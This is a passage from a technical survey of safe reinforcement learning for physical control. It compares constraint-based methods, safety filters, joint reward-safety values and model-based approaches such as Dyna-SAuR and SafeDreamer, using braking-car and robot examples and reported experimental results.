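| Constraint | The reward, and a price on its own safety value in each state | The policy itself |
| Filter | An environment in which dangerous actions have harmless effects | The filter, which must keep running |
| Joint value | A single value that combines reward and safety | The policy itself |

Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s, and the task policy selects coasting for a second, which would make a crash unavoidable. With a constraint, the car coasts and crashes, and the learner receives a penalty. With a filter, the car brakes instead, and the learner records the result as if coasting had caused it. With a joint value, the car also coasts and crashes during training, but the stored value of coasting in that state then becomes negative.

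### Safety as a constraint

The Lagrangian method described in the first section can use a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state instead of a single price on the average cost. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) did this with a limit on the discounted sum of costs. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, put the safety value in its place. With positive values meaning safe, their problem is:

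maximise over π, minimise over λ(s) ≥ 0: the average over starting states of [ Rπ(s) + λ(s) · Vπ(s) ]

Rπ(s) is the expected discounted reward under policy π, and Vπ(s) is the safety value of that policy, not of the safest possible one.

In a state where the policy keeps a positive margin, the multiplier falls to zero and only reward counts. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, a policy that coasts for a second before braking fully has Vπ = −10. The multiplier for this state rises until the policy brakes earlier. At 30 metres, even full braking leaves Vπ at −10, so the multiplier would rise without limit if Yu and colleagues did not cap it. With a cap of 1,000, reducing the overshoot by one metre counts as much as 1,000 units of reward, so reward has almost no influence and the policy brakes as hard as it can. The multiplier network therefore has to learn where the boundary of the safe set lies.

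The value estimates change fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so the slower parts are nearly fixed while each part updates. For finite problems, Yu and colleagues proved that this procedure converges to a locally optimal policy. They also showed that if training starts from every state in the safe set, any policy that satisfies the constraint stays safe when it starts from any of those states.

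In one experiment, a simulated drone had to follow a circle that extended beyond the permitted range of heights. The method learned to follow the circle closely where it lay within the range and to stay within the range elsewhere. A version with a hand-designed barrier function also had no violations, but its drone moved only horizontally. Two methods that penalised violations earned more reward by leaving the permitted range. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides safety only after training, and that it causes more violations early on because it explores the boundary.

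*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) criticised how the method behaves outside the safe set. Suppose a drone starts 30 centimetres above its height limit. Its worst violation is at least 30 centimetres whether it descends at once or hovers forever, so the safety value gives it no reason to descend. The method also assumes deterministic dynamics, but in a random environment even the best policy may have some chance of failure.

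Their algorithm, RESPO, makes two changes. It measures safety by the discounted sum of costs C(s), so every additional second above the limit counts. It also learns an estimate p(s) of the probability that even the safest policy will enter the failure set. The policy then maximises:

(1 − p) · [ R − λ · C ] − p · C

When p is 0, this is the ordinary constrained problem, and when p is 1, the agent ignores the reward and only reduces its costs. Values in between give some weight to both goals.

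Ganai and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments, when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy for this objective returns the agent to the safe set at the lowest possible cost whenever a return is possible. This helps with failures that a system can undo, such as exceeding a speed limit. If a car can no longer stop before the wall, it cannot return to the safe set, and the result guarantees only the lowest-cost outcome.

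The estimate of p has to change more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier. If it changes too fast, it reflects the failures of the current, still poorly trained policy. If it changes too slowly, the multiplier may already be so large that the agent can hardly pursue reward. Both errors reduced the reward in experiments. Discounting also lowers the estimate, because each step back from a failure multiplies p by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.99, a state 100 steps before certain failure has p = 0.37, so reward still gets most of the weight there.

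RESPO had the best overall balance of high reward and few violations in six simulated tasks, but it did not always reach zero violations. In a task with buttons to press and moving obstacles to avoid, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. A Lagrangian method with a violation limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward.

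### Learning behind a perfect filter

Many researchers have assumed that a filter limits how well an agent can eventually perform. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a perfect filter does not. A perfect filter F takes a state and a proposed action and has two properties:

- It always returns a safe action, meaning one after which the system is certain to remain in the largest safe set.
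- It returns every safe proposal unchanged.

The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards have a limit, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. From the learner's point of view, the filter is then just part of the environment, which has the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over all proposals a of [ r(s, F(s, a)) + γ · average of V(s′) ]

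Here V is the task value, and s′ is the state that follows the executed action F(s, a). An ideal learner that knows which actions are safe and chooses only among those has an equation of the same form, but with a maximum over safe actions and no filter. The two maxima are equal because the filter never returns an unsafe action and the agent can execute any safe action by proposing it. The equations are therefore identical and have only one solution, so the best achievable reward is the same for both learners.

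For example, at 50 metres and 20 m/s, the car stays in the safe set if it brakes at 2.34 m/s² or more for the next second. The learner can propose anything from full braking to full acceleration, but the car always brakes at between 2.34 and 5 m/s², the same range an ideal safe driver could use.

The agent therefore never fails during training, whatever actions it proposes. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges with the filter, as long as it still explores enough. A policy whose reward with the filter is within ε of the best possible is also within ε of the best safe policy. These guarantees hold only while the filter is running, and a policy trained with it may be unsafe without it.

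The theorem concerns the end result of learning, not its speed. A filter is useful in practice because it can be reused for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay the same. With a constraint or a joint value, each new task requires learning safety again.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach with a simulated wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a target without touching pillars or a wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. The researchers used model-free reinforcement learning to learn a safety value function and a fallback policy, and built two filters from them. The value filter checks the learned safety value. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the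 robot stops safely.

With the rollout filter, the robot had no violations in either task across five training runs. The value filter allowed some, but fewer than the two baselines: SAC (soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm), with episodes that ended at a violation, and CPO (constrained policy optimization), which limits average costs. Final rewards with both filters matched or exceeded those of the baselines. In the Circle task, the robot learned faster and earned a higher reward with the rollout filter, probably because it wasted less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

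The rollout filter achieved zero collisions while using the simulator as an exact dynamics model at every step, as the implicit safe set algorithm does. The count covers only the task training, which took 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. It excludes any collisions during the 2 million steps used to train the safety policy. The theorem requires a filter that accepts every safe action, but the rollout filter rejects some safe actions when the learned fallback policy can't bring the robot to a stop.

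### When the filter is imperfect

A learned filter can make two kinds of errors. If it rejects safe actions but still keeps the system in a smaller control invariant set, then by the same proof the agent never fails and finds the best policy that stays in that set. For example, if the filter keeps a car at d ≥ v²/6, the agent loses any reward it could have earned by braking later.

If the filter accepts unsafe actions, safety is no longer guaranteed. Training may even lead the agent towards these errors, as it does with errors in a world model, because an unsafe action that the filter accepts may bring more reward than any safe one. Engineers can compensate by raising the threshold. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for their value filter and kept those with the highest reward and fewest violations, which were 0.4 metres for Goal and 0.1 metres for Circle. On a real robot, such a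 search would itself cause violations.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter that needs no dynamics model at run time. It uses ordinary Q-learning, with a reward chosen so that the sign of the value separates safe states from states where failure is unavoidable. Each safe step gives a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher further from failure. Entering the failure set at step t gives a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)).

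The penalty grows over time because discounting would shrink a fixed one. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 at the start of an episode and 273 after 100 steps. Its discounted value at the start is always 100, and the discounted rewards for safe steps always add up to less. A path that ends in failure therefore has a negative total, however long it is. But after 1,000 steps the penalty would be about 2.3 million, so training has to limit the length of episodes.

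The filter executes the task policy's action if its Q-value is above a threshold and otherwise switches to the action with the highest Q-value. With exact values, a threshold of zero keeps the system safe. Sue and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Dubins car whose shortest route to the goal led through a forbidden circle:

| Method | Average reward | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
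| Task policy alone | 46.4 | 2% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 86% |
| Q-learning filter | 7.1 | 100% |
| Lagrangian method | 2.8 | 100% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | −2.1 | 100% |

The filter earned the most reward of the methods without violations, but it used a threshold of 67 instead of zero. It also worked with separately trained task policies. Three of the four had no violations, and the fourth was safe in 98.8% of episodes.

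They then used the filter to keep a soft silicone limb within 30 degrees of vertical. Heated metal coils bend the limb, and its motion is too complicated to describe with equations, so they trained the filter in a simulator learned from recorded movements. The simulator's typical error was about 15 degrees, half the permitted range. The limb stayed within the limit only after they raised the threshold to 90, which made the filter very conservative. Although the filter runs without a dynamics model, its training depended on one, and that model's errors reduced how far the limb could move.

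### Jerky switching

A switching filter can make the car alternate between cruising and full braking, as described earlier. Sue and colleagues add that a task policy and a safety policy with conflicting aims can block each other, so the robot stops making progress.

Oh and colleagues keep the filter running while the task policy learns. The policy is then trained on the effects of every intervention, so it learns to avoid switching back and forth if that lowers the reward. This doesn't help if the reward doesn't account for jerky motion, because the theorem guarantees only the total reward. In that case, an engineer can add a penalty for abrupt changes or use a barrier filter, which intervenes earlier and more gently. Neither remedy changes a task policy that finished training before the filter was added.

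### Action aliasing

Action aliasing occurs when a filter turns many different proposals into the same executed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studied it for filters that choose the closest safe action. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, such a filter turns every proposal from gentle braking to full acceleration into braking at 2.34 m/s². These proposals cover 73% of the car's range of actions, and all have the same reward and next state. Proposing slightly more braking therefore makes no difference, so a learner that improves its policy by small changes gets no information about which direction is better.

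How much this matters depends on where the filter sits. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic has to learn that the value is flat across these proposals. It does so only approximately, and some slope from the neighbouring safe actions may remain. If the filter is the last layer of the policy, the learner computes its gradient through the filter:

change in value = (effect of the executed action on value) × (effect of the proposal on the executed action) × (effect of the policy's parameters on the proposal)

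For the car, the middle factor is zero whenever the filter intervenes, so the product is zero. With several action variables, the learner loses the learning signal only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe actions. A car that also steers could still learn to steer better while the filter controls its braking.

When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. In the example, coasting needs a correction of 2.34 m/s² and full acceleration one of 7.34 m/s², so coasting now scores better, which steers the learner toward the safe action. With a perfect filter, the penalty doesn't change the best policy, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the safe action itself. A policy that explores at random near the boundary will still incur the penalty sometimes, so a large one may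 push the agent further from the boundary than necessary.

For a filter inside the policy, researchers add a similar term directly to the policy's loss. Markgraf and colleagues proposed a version closer to the penalty used for filters in the environment. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same whether the filter is inside the policy or in the environment. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was inside the policy, but with suitable remedies this arrangement matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments. These results are consistent with the theorem because aliasing doesn't change the best policy, though it can prevent a gradient-based learner from finding it.

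### One value for reward and safety

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, which Rao, Jayanth and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids both problems by doing without corrections. The agent learns one joint value and always chooses the action for which it is highest. Without disturbances, the equation is:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · min{ r, K · g(s) } + γ · min{ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), K · Vsafe(s, a) }

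Vsafe(s, a) is the safety value of taking action a and then following the agent's policy, and K is a constant that converts metres of margin into units of reward. If the safety terms are large, both minima equal the task terms and the equation becomes the ordinary equation for rewards. If the policy leads to a failure, Vsafe is negative and caps the joint value, however much reward the agent would collect before failing.

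Suppose the car is at 50 metres and 20 m/s, with γ = 0.9, K = 10 and a reward of 1 for this step. The policy will brake fully from the next second onwards, and the safety value is not discounted. Coasting now leads to a later value of 8 but a safety value of −10 metres, so its joint value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.9. Braking now leads to a later value of 7 and a safety value of +10 metres, so its joint value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.4. The agent brakes because braking has the higher joint value.

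The cap has to use the safety of the agent's own policy, because a safe option doesn't keep the agent safe unless the agent takes it. From 60 metres at 20 m/s, the car can coast for one second and still stop only if it then brakes fully. If its policy would keep coasting, the value of coasting should already be negative.

This creates a circular dependence, since the safety value depends on the policy, the policy depends on the joint value, and the joint value depends on the safety value. Each of the two equations is a contraction if the other value stays fixed. But the two together may not be a contraction, because a tiny change in the joint value can switch the best action and change the safety value abruptly. Rao and colleagues therefore let the safety value learn much faster than the joint value, so that it keeps up with the current policy.

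They proved that for finite numbers of states, actions and disturbances, this procedure converges to the best policy among those that never leave the safe set. The proof assumes that learning at some point comes close to a joint value that already separates safe from unsafe actions, but doesn't show that learning gets there from an arbitrary start. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent stays in the safe set during training.

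K has to be large enough that the cap never interferes in safe states. For rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem requires K ≥ 101/δ, where δ is the smallest safety value that a safe policy can have anywhere in the safe set. If δ is half a metre, K has to be at least 202. The car's safe set includes states from which it can only just stop, so δ is zero and no finite K is enough. In that case, the lost reward still shrinks towards zero as K grows, provided that keeping a tiny extra margin reduces the reward only slightly.

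Rao and colleagues checked this on a point moving along a line, with about 60,000 states and exact calculation instead of neural networks. The point had to stay within 1 unit of the centre but earned the most reward at 1.2, outside the permitted range. None of the methods had any violations, so the comparison is about lost reward:

| Method | Average reward lost, compared with the best safe policy |
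|---|---|
| Task values, choosing only among safe actions | 0.30 |
| Task policy with closest safe action | 0.30 |
| Task policy with switching filter | 0.45 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.54 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.61 |

The joint value was perfect with the largest K but did worse than every filter with the smaller values of K. The first three methods used task values learned without any safety limit. Oh and colleagues' theorem implies that a task policy trained behind the same exact filter would also lose nothing in the end.

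For larger systems, they trained neural networks with a version called JointSAC. It controlled simulated walking and balancing robots in 11 environments while an adversary pushed the robot's body. In three environments, the robot had to stay upright, and in the other eight it also had to obey a speed limit. The baselines were a switching filter, two Lagrangian methods and PCPO, which corrects each policy update to satisfy a cost limit. Each result is an average over 1,500 test episodes, with the number of unsafe steps per episode in brackets:

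| Environment | JointSAC | Switching filter | PCPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0) | 1,374 (0) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 (0) | 1,000 (0) | 35 (1.00) | 506 (0.60) | 1,000 (0) |
| Two-legged walker | 2,870 (0) | 973 (0) | 850 (0.01) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Walker with speed limit | 2,057 (0.02) | 576 (0.21) | 829 (0.11) | 1,178 (1.52) | 433 (0.60) |

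JointSAC and the switching filter each had no unsafe steps in seven of the 11 environments. JointSAC's worst result was 0.03 unsafe steps per episode, or roughly 45 in 1,500 episodes, while the filter's worst was 0.35. The larger difference was in reward, where JointSAC beat the filter in every environment except the pendulum.

JointSAC's success depended partly on tuning. Rao and colleagues chose K separately for each type of robot, between 200 and 1,200, as the highest value that caused no violations or instability. Higher values made training unstable for the walker, although the theory calls for K as large as possible. The method also needs a graded safety margin and full knowledge of the state, so it would not yet work for a failure that only a camera can detect.

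The comparison with the filter also leaves out the arrangement that Oh and colleagues recommend, which is to train the task policy with the filter active. In these tests, the filter corrected a task policy that had learned without it, so the policy could keep proposing actions that the filter had to reject. The results show that learning reward and safety together works better than adding a switching filter afterwards, but they don't show whether it also works better than training with the filter active.

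## Does learning a dynamics model make training safer?

An agent trained with a constraint or a joint value learns what is dangerous partly by making mistakes. With a learned dynamics model, it could make some of those mistakes in simulated rollouts instead of in the environment.

An agent with a good model can learn without moving that coasting for a second from 50 metres at 20 m/s is fatal, whereas an agent without a model has to crash, perhaps many times, to learn this. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, four methods trained their driving agents entirely inside a learned simulator, so these agents, unlike the model-free DrQ-v2, never drove onto real grass during training. This comparison doesn't cover the collection of data for the simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots that follow language instructions inside a learned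 video model, also classes model-based methods as able to avoid violations before they occur in the real world.

A model can also reduce the number of real steps the agent needs. In Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the agent learns a model from its real steps and uses it to generate extra practice steps for an ordinary learning algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, compares Dyna in a maze with Q-learning, which doesn't learn a model. Q-learning needed 531,000 real steps to find the best policy and Dyna needed 62,000, although Dyna performed about six times as many updates. If an agent crashed once every 10,000 real steps, it would crash about 53 times with Q-learning and 6 times with Dyna.

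The argument against relying on a model is that an early model is wrong where it has no data. The car's first recordings probably show gentle driving and little hard braking, so the crashes it simulates near the boundary of the safe set are guesses. To correct the model, the agent needs real data from the dangerous states that the model was supposed to help it avoid. Since optimisation tends to exploit model errors, the agent may also head for those states too early.

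### Dyna-SAuR

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, regard safe learning without any prior knowledge as an ill-defined problem. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, which they released in April, therefore starts with a definition of failure and some recorded data. It then repeats three steps:

1. It trains seven networks on all the real data so far to predict the next state. State-action pairs for which the uncertainty of the prediction stays below a threshold form the certain set.
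2. It trains a safety filter entirely on rollouts from this model. A rollout fails if it enters the failure set or leaves the certain set.
3. It trains a task policy with the filter running, using both model rollouts and 40,000 steps in the real environment, and adds the real steps to the data.

UNISafe also treats unfamiliar transitions as failures, but it learns from a fixed set of recordings. Dyna-SAuR keeps collecting data, so the certain set can grow and the filter can become less strict. If the car's first recordings included braking only up to 3 m/s², the filter might initially keep the car at about d ≥ v²/6. Later data with harder braking would let the filter allow states closer to the true boundary.

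The filter limits the available actions. In one of the test tasks, the action is a force between −1 and +1, and the filter outputs a number u. The sign of u determines which side of a limit is permitted, and its size determines how strict the limit is. For example, u = 0.25 permits every force of at least −0.5, and u = 0.75 permits only forces of at least 0.5. If the task policy proposes a forbidden force, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. With several action variables, the limit becomes a flat boundary through the space of actions.

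The filter earns a reward of 1 for every safe and certain step and a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for a failure. If the failure comes after T safe steps, the total discounted reward is:

Q = (1 − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is −100 for an immediate failure, zero for a failure 69 steps away and close to 100 for a very distant one. The value therefore shows roughly how long the filter can keep the system safe. Training also penalises large values of u, because the filter could otherwise be stricter than necessary.

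Many model rollouts start from states shortly before an earlier failure, where the filter needs the most training. Others start from states in high-reward rollouts, where an overcautious filter would hurt task performance most. The agent failed more often during training when starting states were not chosen this way.

### Failures during training

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In the first, a cart had to drive to a goal while keeping a pole nearly upright. In the second, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables had to walk quickly without tilting its torso too far. They plotted total failures on a logarithmic scale for three other methods:

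| Method | How it handles safety | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-SAuR | Filter learned inside an uncertainty-aware model | At most one on the cart task |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Model-free, with a limit on average cost | At least 100 times as many as Dyna-SAuR |
| DH-RL | Filter learned by interacting with a simulator | At least 100 times as many |
| Infoprop-Dyna | Uncertainty-aware model, but no safety mechanism | At least 100 times as many |

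Dyna-SAuR also earned the highest reward of the three safe methods on the cart task and matched PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. Infoprop-Dyna earned more than any of them on both tasks.

The result for Infoprop-Dyna shows that learning a dynamics model did not by itself make training safer. Infoprop-Dyna had the same initial data as Dyna-SAuR and also learned a dynamics model with uncertainty estimates, but it used the model only to earn reward. Dyna-SAuR's training was safer because it used its model to train a filter.

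*RECREG* (2026) contains similar evidence from Safety Gym. It compares DreamerV3, which learns a world model but has no safety constraint, with three methods that aim to reduce violations. On a task in which a simple robot has to reach a goal, the results were:

| Method | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 22.2 | 5.6% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 19.1 | 1.1% |
| DEEP-RECREG, a safety filter with a recovery policy | 17.3 | 0.5% |
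| AMBS, another safety filter | 16.7 | 0.4% |

The two filters reduced violations more than tenfold but also reduced the return by about a quarter. The difference between the filters is well within the variation across runs.

Dyna-SAuR's failure count excludes the initial data collection, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. A robot that acts 50 times a second would need about 22 hours to take 4 million steps. PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL trained for the same number of steps before their counts began, so every method had equal prior experience. But any falls in that period could also damage a real robot. The walker's initial data came from a partly trained agent that could already step forward and keep its balance, and that agent presumably fell many times while learning to do so.

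The region where the model was certain grew much less for the walker than for the cart, and the walker's performance stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues say the main limitation is exploring systems with many state variables. If a filter keeps the agent where the model is certain, the agent can't easily collect the data that would make the model certain elsewhere.

Other papers count violations in different ways, so their numbers are hard to compare. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), ordinary PPO violated its constraints in 4.6% of training episodes. A method that plans ahead and stops an episode when the agent approaches a cautious estimate of the safety boundary had no violations in ten runs. It stopped episodes very often at first, but learned faster than the other methods because it had a smaller space to explore. *CAPSULE*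 (2026) trains a set of dynamics models on offline data and had the fewest violations of any method on a hopping robot. However, it counted violations in ten test episodes after each update, which leaves out those during exploration.

### SafeDreamer

An earlier landmark is SafeDreamer, which Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, built on DreamerV3. Its world model predicts costs as well as rewards. In one version, the agent plans at every step:

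1. It imagines many sequences of actions and predicts the reward and cost of each.
2. If enough sequences stay below the cost limit, it keeps the ones among them with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps the ones with the lowest cost.
3. It generates new sequences similar to those it kept, repeats the selection several times, and carries out only the first action of the final plan.

The plan covers a short horizon, so the program scales up its predicted cost to a whole episode. For example, if a 15-step plan has a predicted cost of 0.03, the estimate for a 1,000-step episode is 2. Another version trains a policy on imagined 15-step rollouts, with a Lagrangian penalty on cost, so it doesn't need to plan at run time.

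Huang and colleagues reported that SafeDreamer incurred almost zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including some where the agent had only camera images. But SafeDreamer doesn't aim to prevent violations from the first step of training. It starts with data that a random policy collects in the environment, and the weight it puts on cost depends on the costs the agent then incurs there.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) confirms SafeDreamer's low number of violations but reports that it lost a lot of reward and learned nothing on goal-reaching tasks with two four-legged robots, Doggo and Ant. On the Ant task, it could not start collecting data, because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the robot's episodes may end sooner. Model-free methods learned both tasks. The same paper presents another model-based method that performed well with almost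 no violations, so the problem seems to lie in SafeDreamer's design rather than in world models generally.

### A safety critic with and without a model

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) provide the most direct comparison of model-based and model-free safety, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with a safety critic, a network that estimates whether the robot will stay upright for a set number of steps. A horizon of 25 steps (half a second) worked best, and at 50 steps the critic became too cautious.

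A filter then corrects actions that would lower the critic's value too quickly. It needs to know what the value will be after an action, and Ju and colleagues compared two ways to find out:

- The state critic takes only a state as input. A nominal dynamics model, the physics simulator with its standard settings, predicts the next state, and the critic evaluates that prediction.
- The state-action critic takes the state and the action as inputs and estimates the next value directly, as a Q-function does. It needs no dynamics model when the filter is running.

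They tested both with random noise in the robot's actions and with sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground:

| Condition | Better critic |
|---|---|
| Occasional action noise | State-action critic, slightly |
| Frequent action noise | State critic with the nominal model |
| Pushes and changed terrain | State-action critic, clearly |

Ju and colleagues think the state-action critic did worse with frequent noise because the noisy action is one of its inputs. The nominal model had more trouble when the dynamics changed. In one run on uneven ground with strong pushes, it predicted that the safety value would fall to about 0.5, but the value at the state the robot reached was close to 1. With the paper's settings, the filter accepts a fall from 1 to 0.75 in one step, so the false prediction led to an unnecessary correction. An error in the other direction could make the filter miss a fall.

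The state-action critic had learned from simulations with varied masses, delays and pushes, so its estimates already included some of this variation. It still did worse on unfamiliar terrain, classifying 18% of unsafe episodes as safe on uneven ground, compared with 8% on flat ground.

The nominal model in this experiment was fixed, not learned from the robot's experience, so the result doesn't show that learning a model makes safety worse. A model trained on the same varied simulations might have done better. Both critics also learned from simulated falls, so the comparison tests how well a filter handles changed dynamics but doesn't measure how many real falls it takes to train one.

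### When a learned model makes learning worse

A dynamics model reduces failures during training only if it helps the agent learn. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found that whether it helps depends heavily on the benchmark. They studied MBPO (model-based policy optimization), a popular Dyna-style method that adds a learned model to SAC (soft actor-critic). The model generates 95% of the steps in each training batch.

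On six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a suite of simulated control problems, MBPO learned faster than SAC and earned more reward. On the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar tasks and the same physics engine, it usually did worse than SAC, and on nearly half of 15 tasks it never improved on a random policy. A second Dyna-style method, ALM, showed the same pattern. MBPO's rollouts were only one step long, so the failures were not due to errors that accumulate over long rollouts.

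The model's typical prediction error fell well below 25% in the Gym tasks, but stayed above 25% in the tasks where MBPO failed, and above 100% for a hopping robot. Better predictions alone were not enough, however, because MBPO still failed to beat SAC consistently in four of six tasks when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the learned model with the exact simulator.

In their follow-up paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced MBPO's failures to two causes. First, the network predicted the reward and the next state together, although their numerical scales were very different, so training neglected the reward and the model predicted rewards near zero. Second, the network predicted the next state as a change from the current one rather than directly, which made its predictions less certain on these tasks. With both problems fixed, MBPO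 beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had failed, but neither fix was enough alone.

On one task, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested two variants of MBPO that reject or penalise uncertain predictions, and both failed until they received the same fixes. So a check for uncertainty, like the one in Dyna-SAuR, doesn't necessarily catch a flaw in how the model learns. A model that predicts costs might also have the scaling problem. If it underestimated costs in the same way as rewards, dangerous actions would look harmless. The experiments measured only reward, so they didn't test this possibility.

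### How model errors add up

Model-based methods have a reputation for compounding errors, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Nan Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that theory doesn't support this explanation. For a fixed policy, a standard result limits the difference between the return in the model and the real return:

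difference ≤ V_max / (1 − γ) · average one-step error

With γ = 0.99, an average one-step error of 0.001 in the learned dynamics model can change the return by at most a tenth of V_max, the largest possible return. The one-step error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of all next states. The bound on the change in return grows only in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while the errors of popular model-free methods can grow with the square of that horizon when they search for the best policy.

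Jiang suggests that the one-step error itself is the problem. Many neural-network models predict a single next state and are trained to minimise its distance from the true one. If a model predicts that the car will end up 10 centimetres from its true position, that distance is small. But the one-step error in the bound takes its maximum value of 2, because the predicted state has no chance of occurring.

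A small distance is still good enough if the value function is smooth, as the car's safety value is. At 20 m/s, an error of 0.1 m/s in the speed changes d − v²/10 by about 0.4 metres. A yes-or-no crash label is not smooth, since a tiny error can change it from a safe stop to a crash. This is another reason to prefer graded margins when learning a safety function from a model.

The bound also uses the model's average error over states that the policy visits in the real environment. Accuracy on gentle driving therefore does not guarantee accuracy for a policy that brakes late, which is the original objection to relying on an early model.

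Jiang describes a further problem with latent models. If the dynamics are random and training rewards an encoder for making its own next latent state predictable, the encoder can improve its score by discarding whatever is hard to predict. A safety filter may need that information, as with the block that the maze model dropped.

### Problems that black-box methods cannot solve efficiently

Some problems also take a lot of computation to solve without an explicit model. *A Limitation on Black-Box Dynamics Approaches to Reinforcement Learning* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2025) proves this for a large class of methods that includes model-free learning and some model-based planners, such as AlphaZero. These methods treat the dynamics as a black box. They can try actions and evaluate the resulting states, but they don't use the structure of the states to work out which actions lead where.

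*Efficiency Separation between RL Methods* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains the construction. Each episode starts at random on one of two branches. On the first, the agent has no control but sometimes reaches a rewarding state by luck. On the second, it has full control, but only one sequence of actions leads to the reward, and the number of sequences doubles with each additional choice. A black-box method has to search through them, so the amount of searching grows exponentially with the length of the task.

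A simple goal-conditioned algorithm avoids the search. It records random episodes and what the rewarding state looks like, and learns which actions lead to which final states. It can then choose the actions that lead to the rewarding state on the second branch, even if it has never reached that state there. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially. In experiments, Q-learning and PPO failed as the task became longer, even with 50 times as much data as the goal-conditioned method. The goal-conditioned method kept working for much longer tasks.

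Pinon and colleagues built these problems for their proof, which is about reward. A similar difficulty could arise in safety if only one precise sequence of actions recovers a system from a dangerous state. A black-box learner might then need a huge number of failed attempts to find it. AlphaZero has a model but shares this limitation because it uses the model only to try actions. Methods that learn which actions produce a given outcome, or that plan using the model's equations or gradients, can avoid it.

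### What each route needs

Dyna-SAuR can reduce real failures without a simulator, but it doesn't guarantee safety in every state. According to *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025), guarantees for a whole state space typically require strong prior knowledge, such as Lipschitz constants. The table compares what the main approaches need. "Real failures" are failures on the system where the agent will operate, although most of the experiments only simulated that system.

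| Route | Real failures | Simulator | Offline failure data | Known constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Q-learning on the real system | Many | No | No | No |
| Safety Q-learning in a simulator | None during training | Yes | No | Those built into the simulator |
| Implicit safe set algorithm | None if the simulator is exact | Yes, at every decision | No | Top speed and maximum braking rate |
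| Latent safety filter | Those in the recordings | No | Yes | No |
| Uncertainty-aware latent filter | Those in the recordings | No | Yes, but less | No |
| SafeDreamer | Some, while it learns to predict costs | No | No | No |
| Dyna-SAuR | Few, after the initial data | No | Recordings, but not necessarily of failures | No |
| Verified transition tables | Those in the samples, unless a simulator provides them | In practice, yes | Samples from the whole state space | Lipschitz constant |
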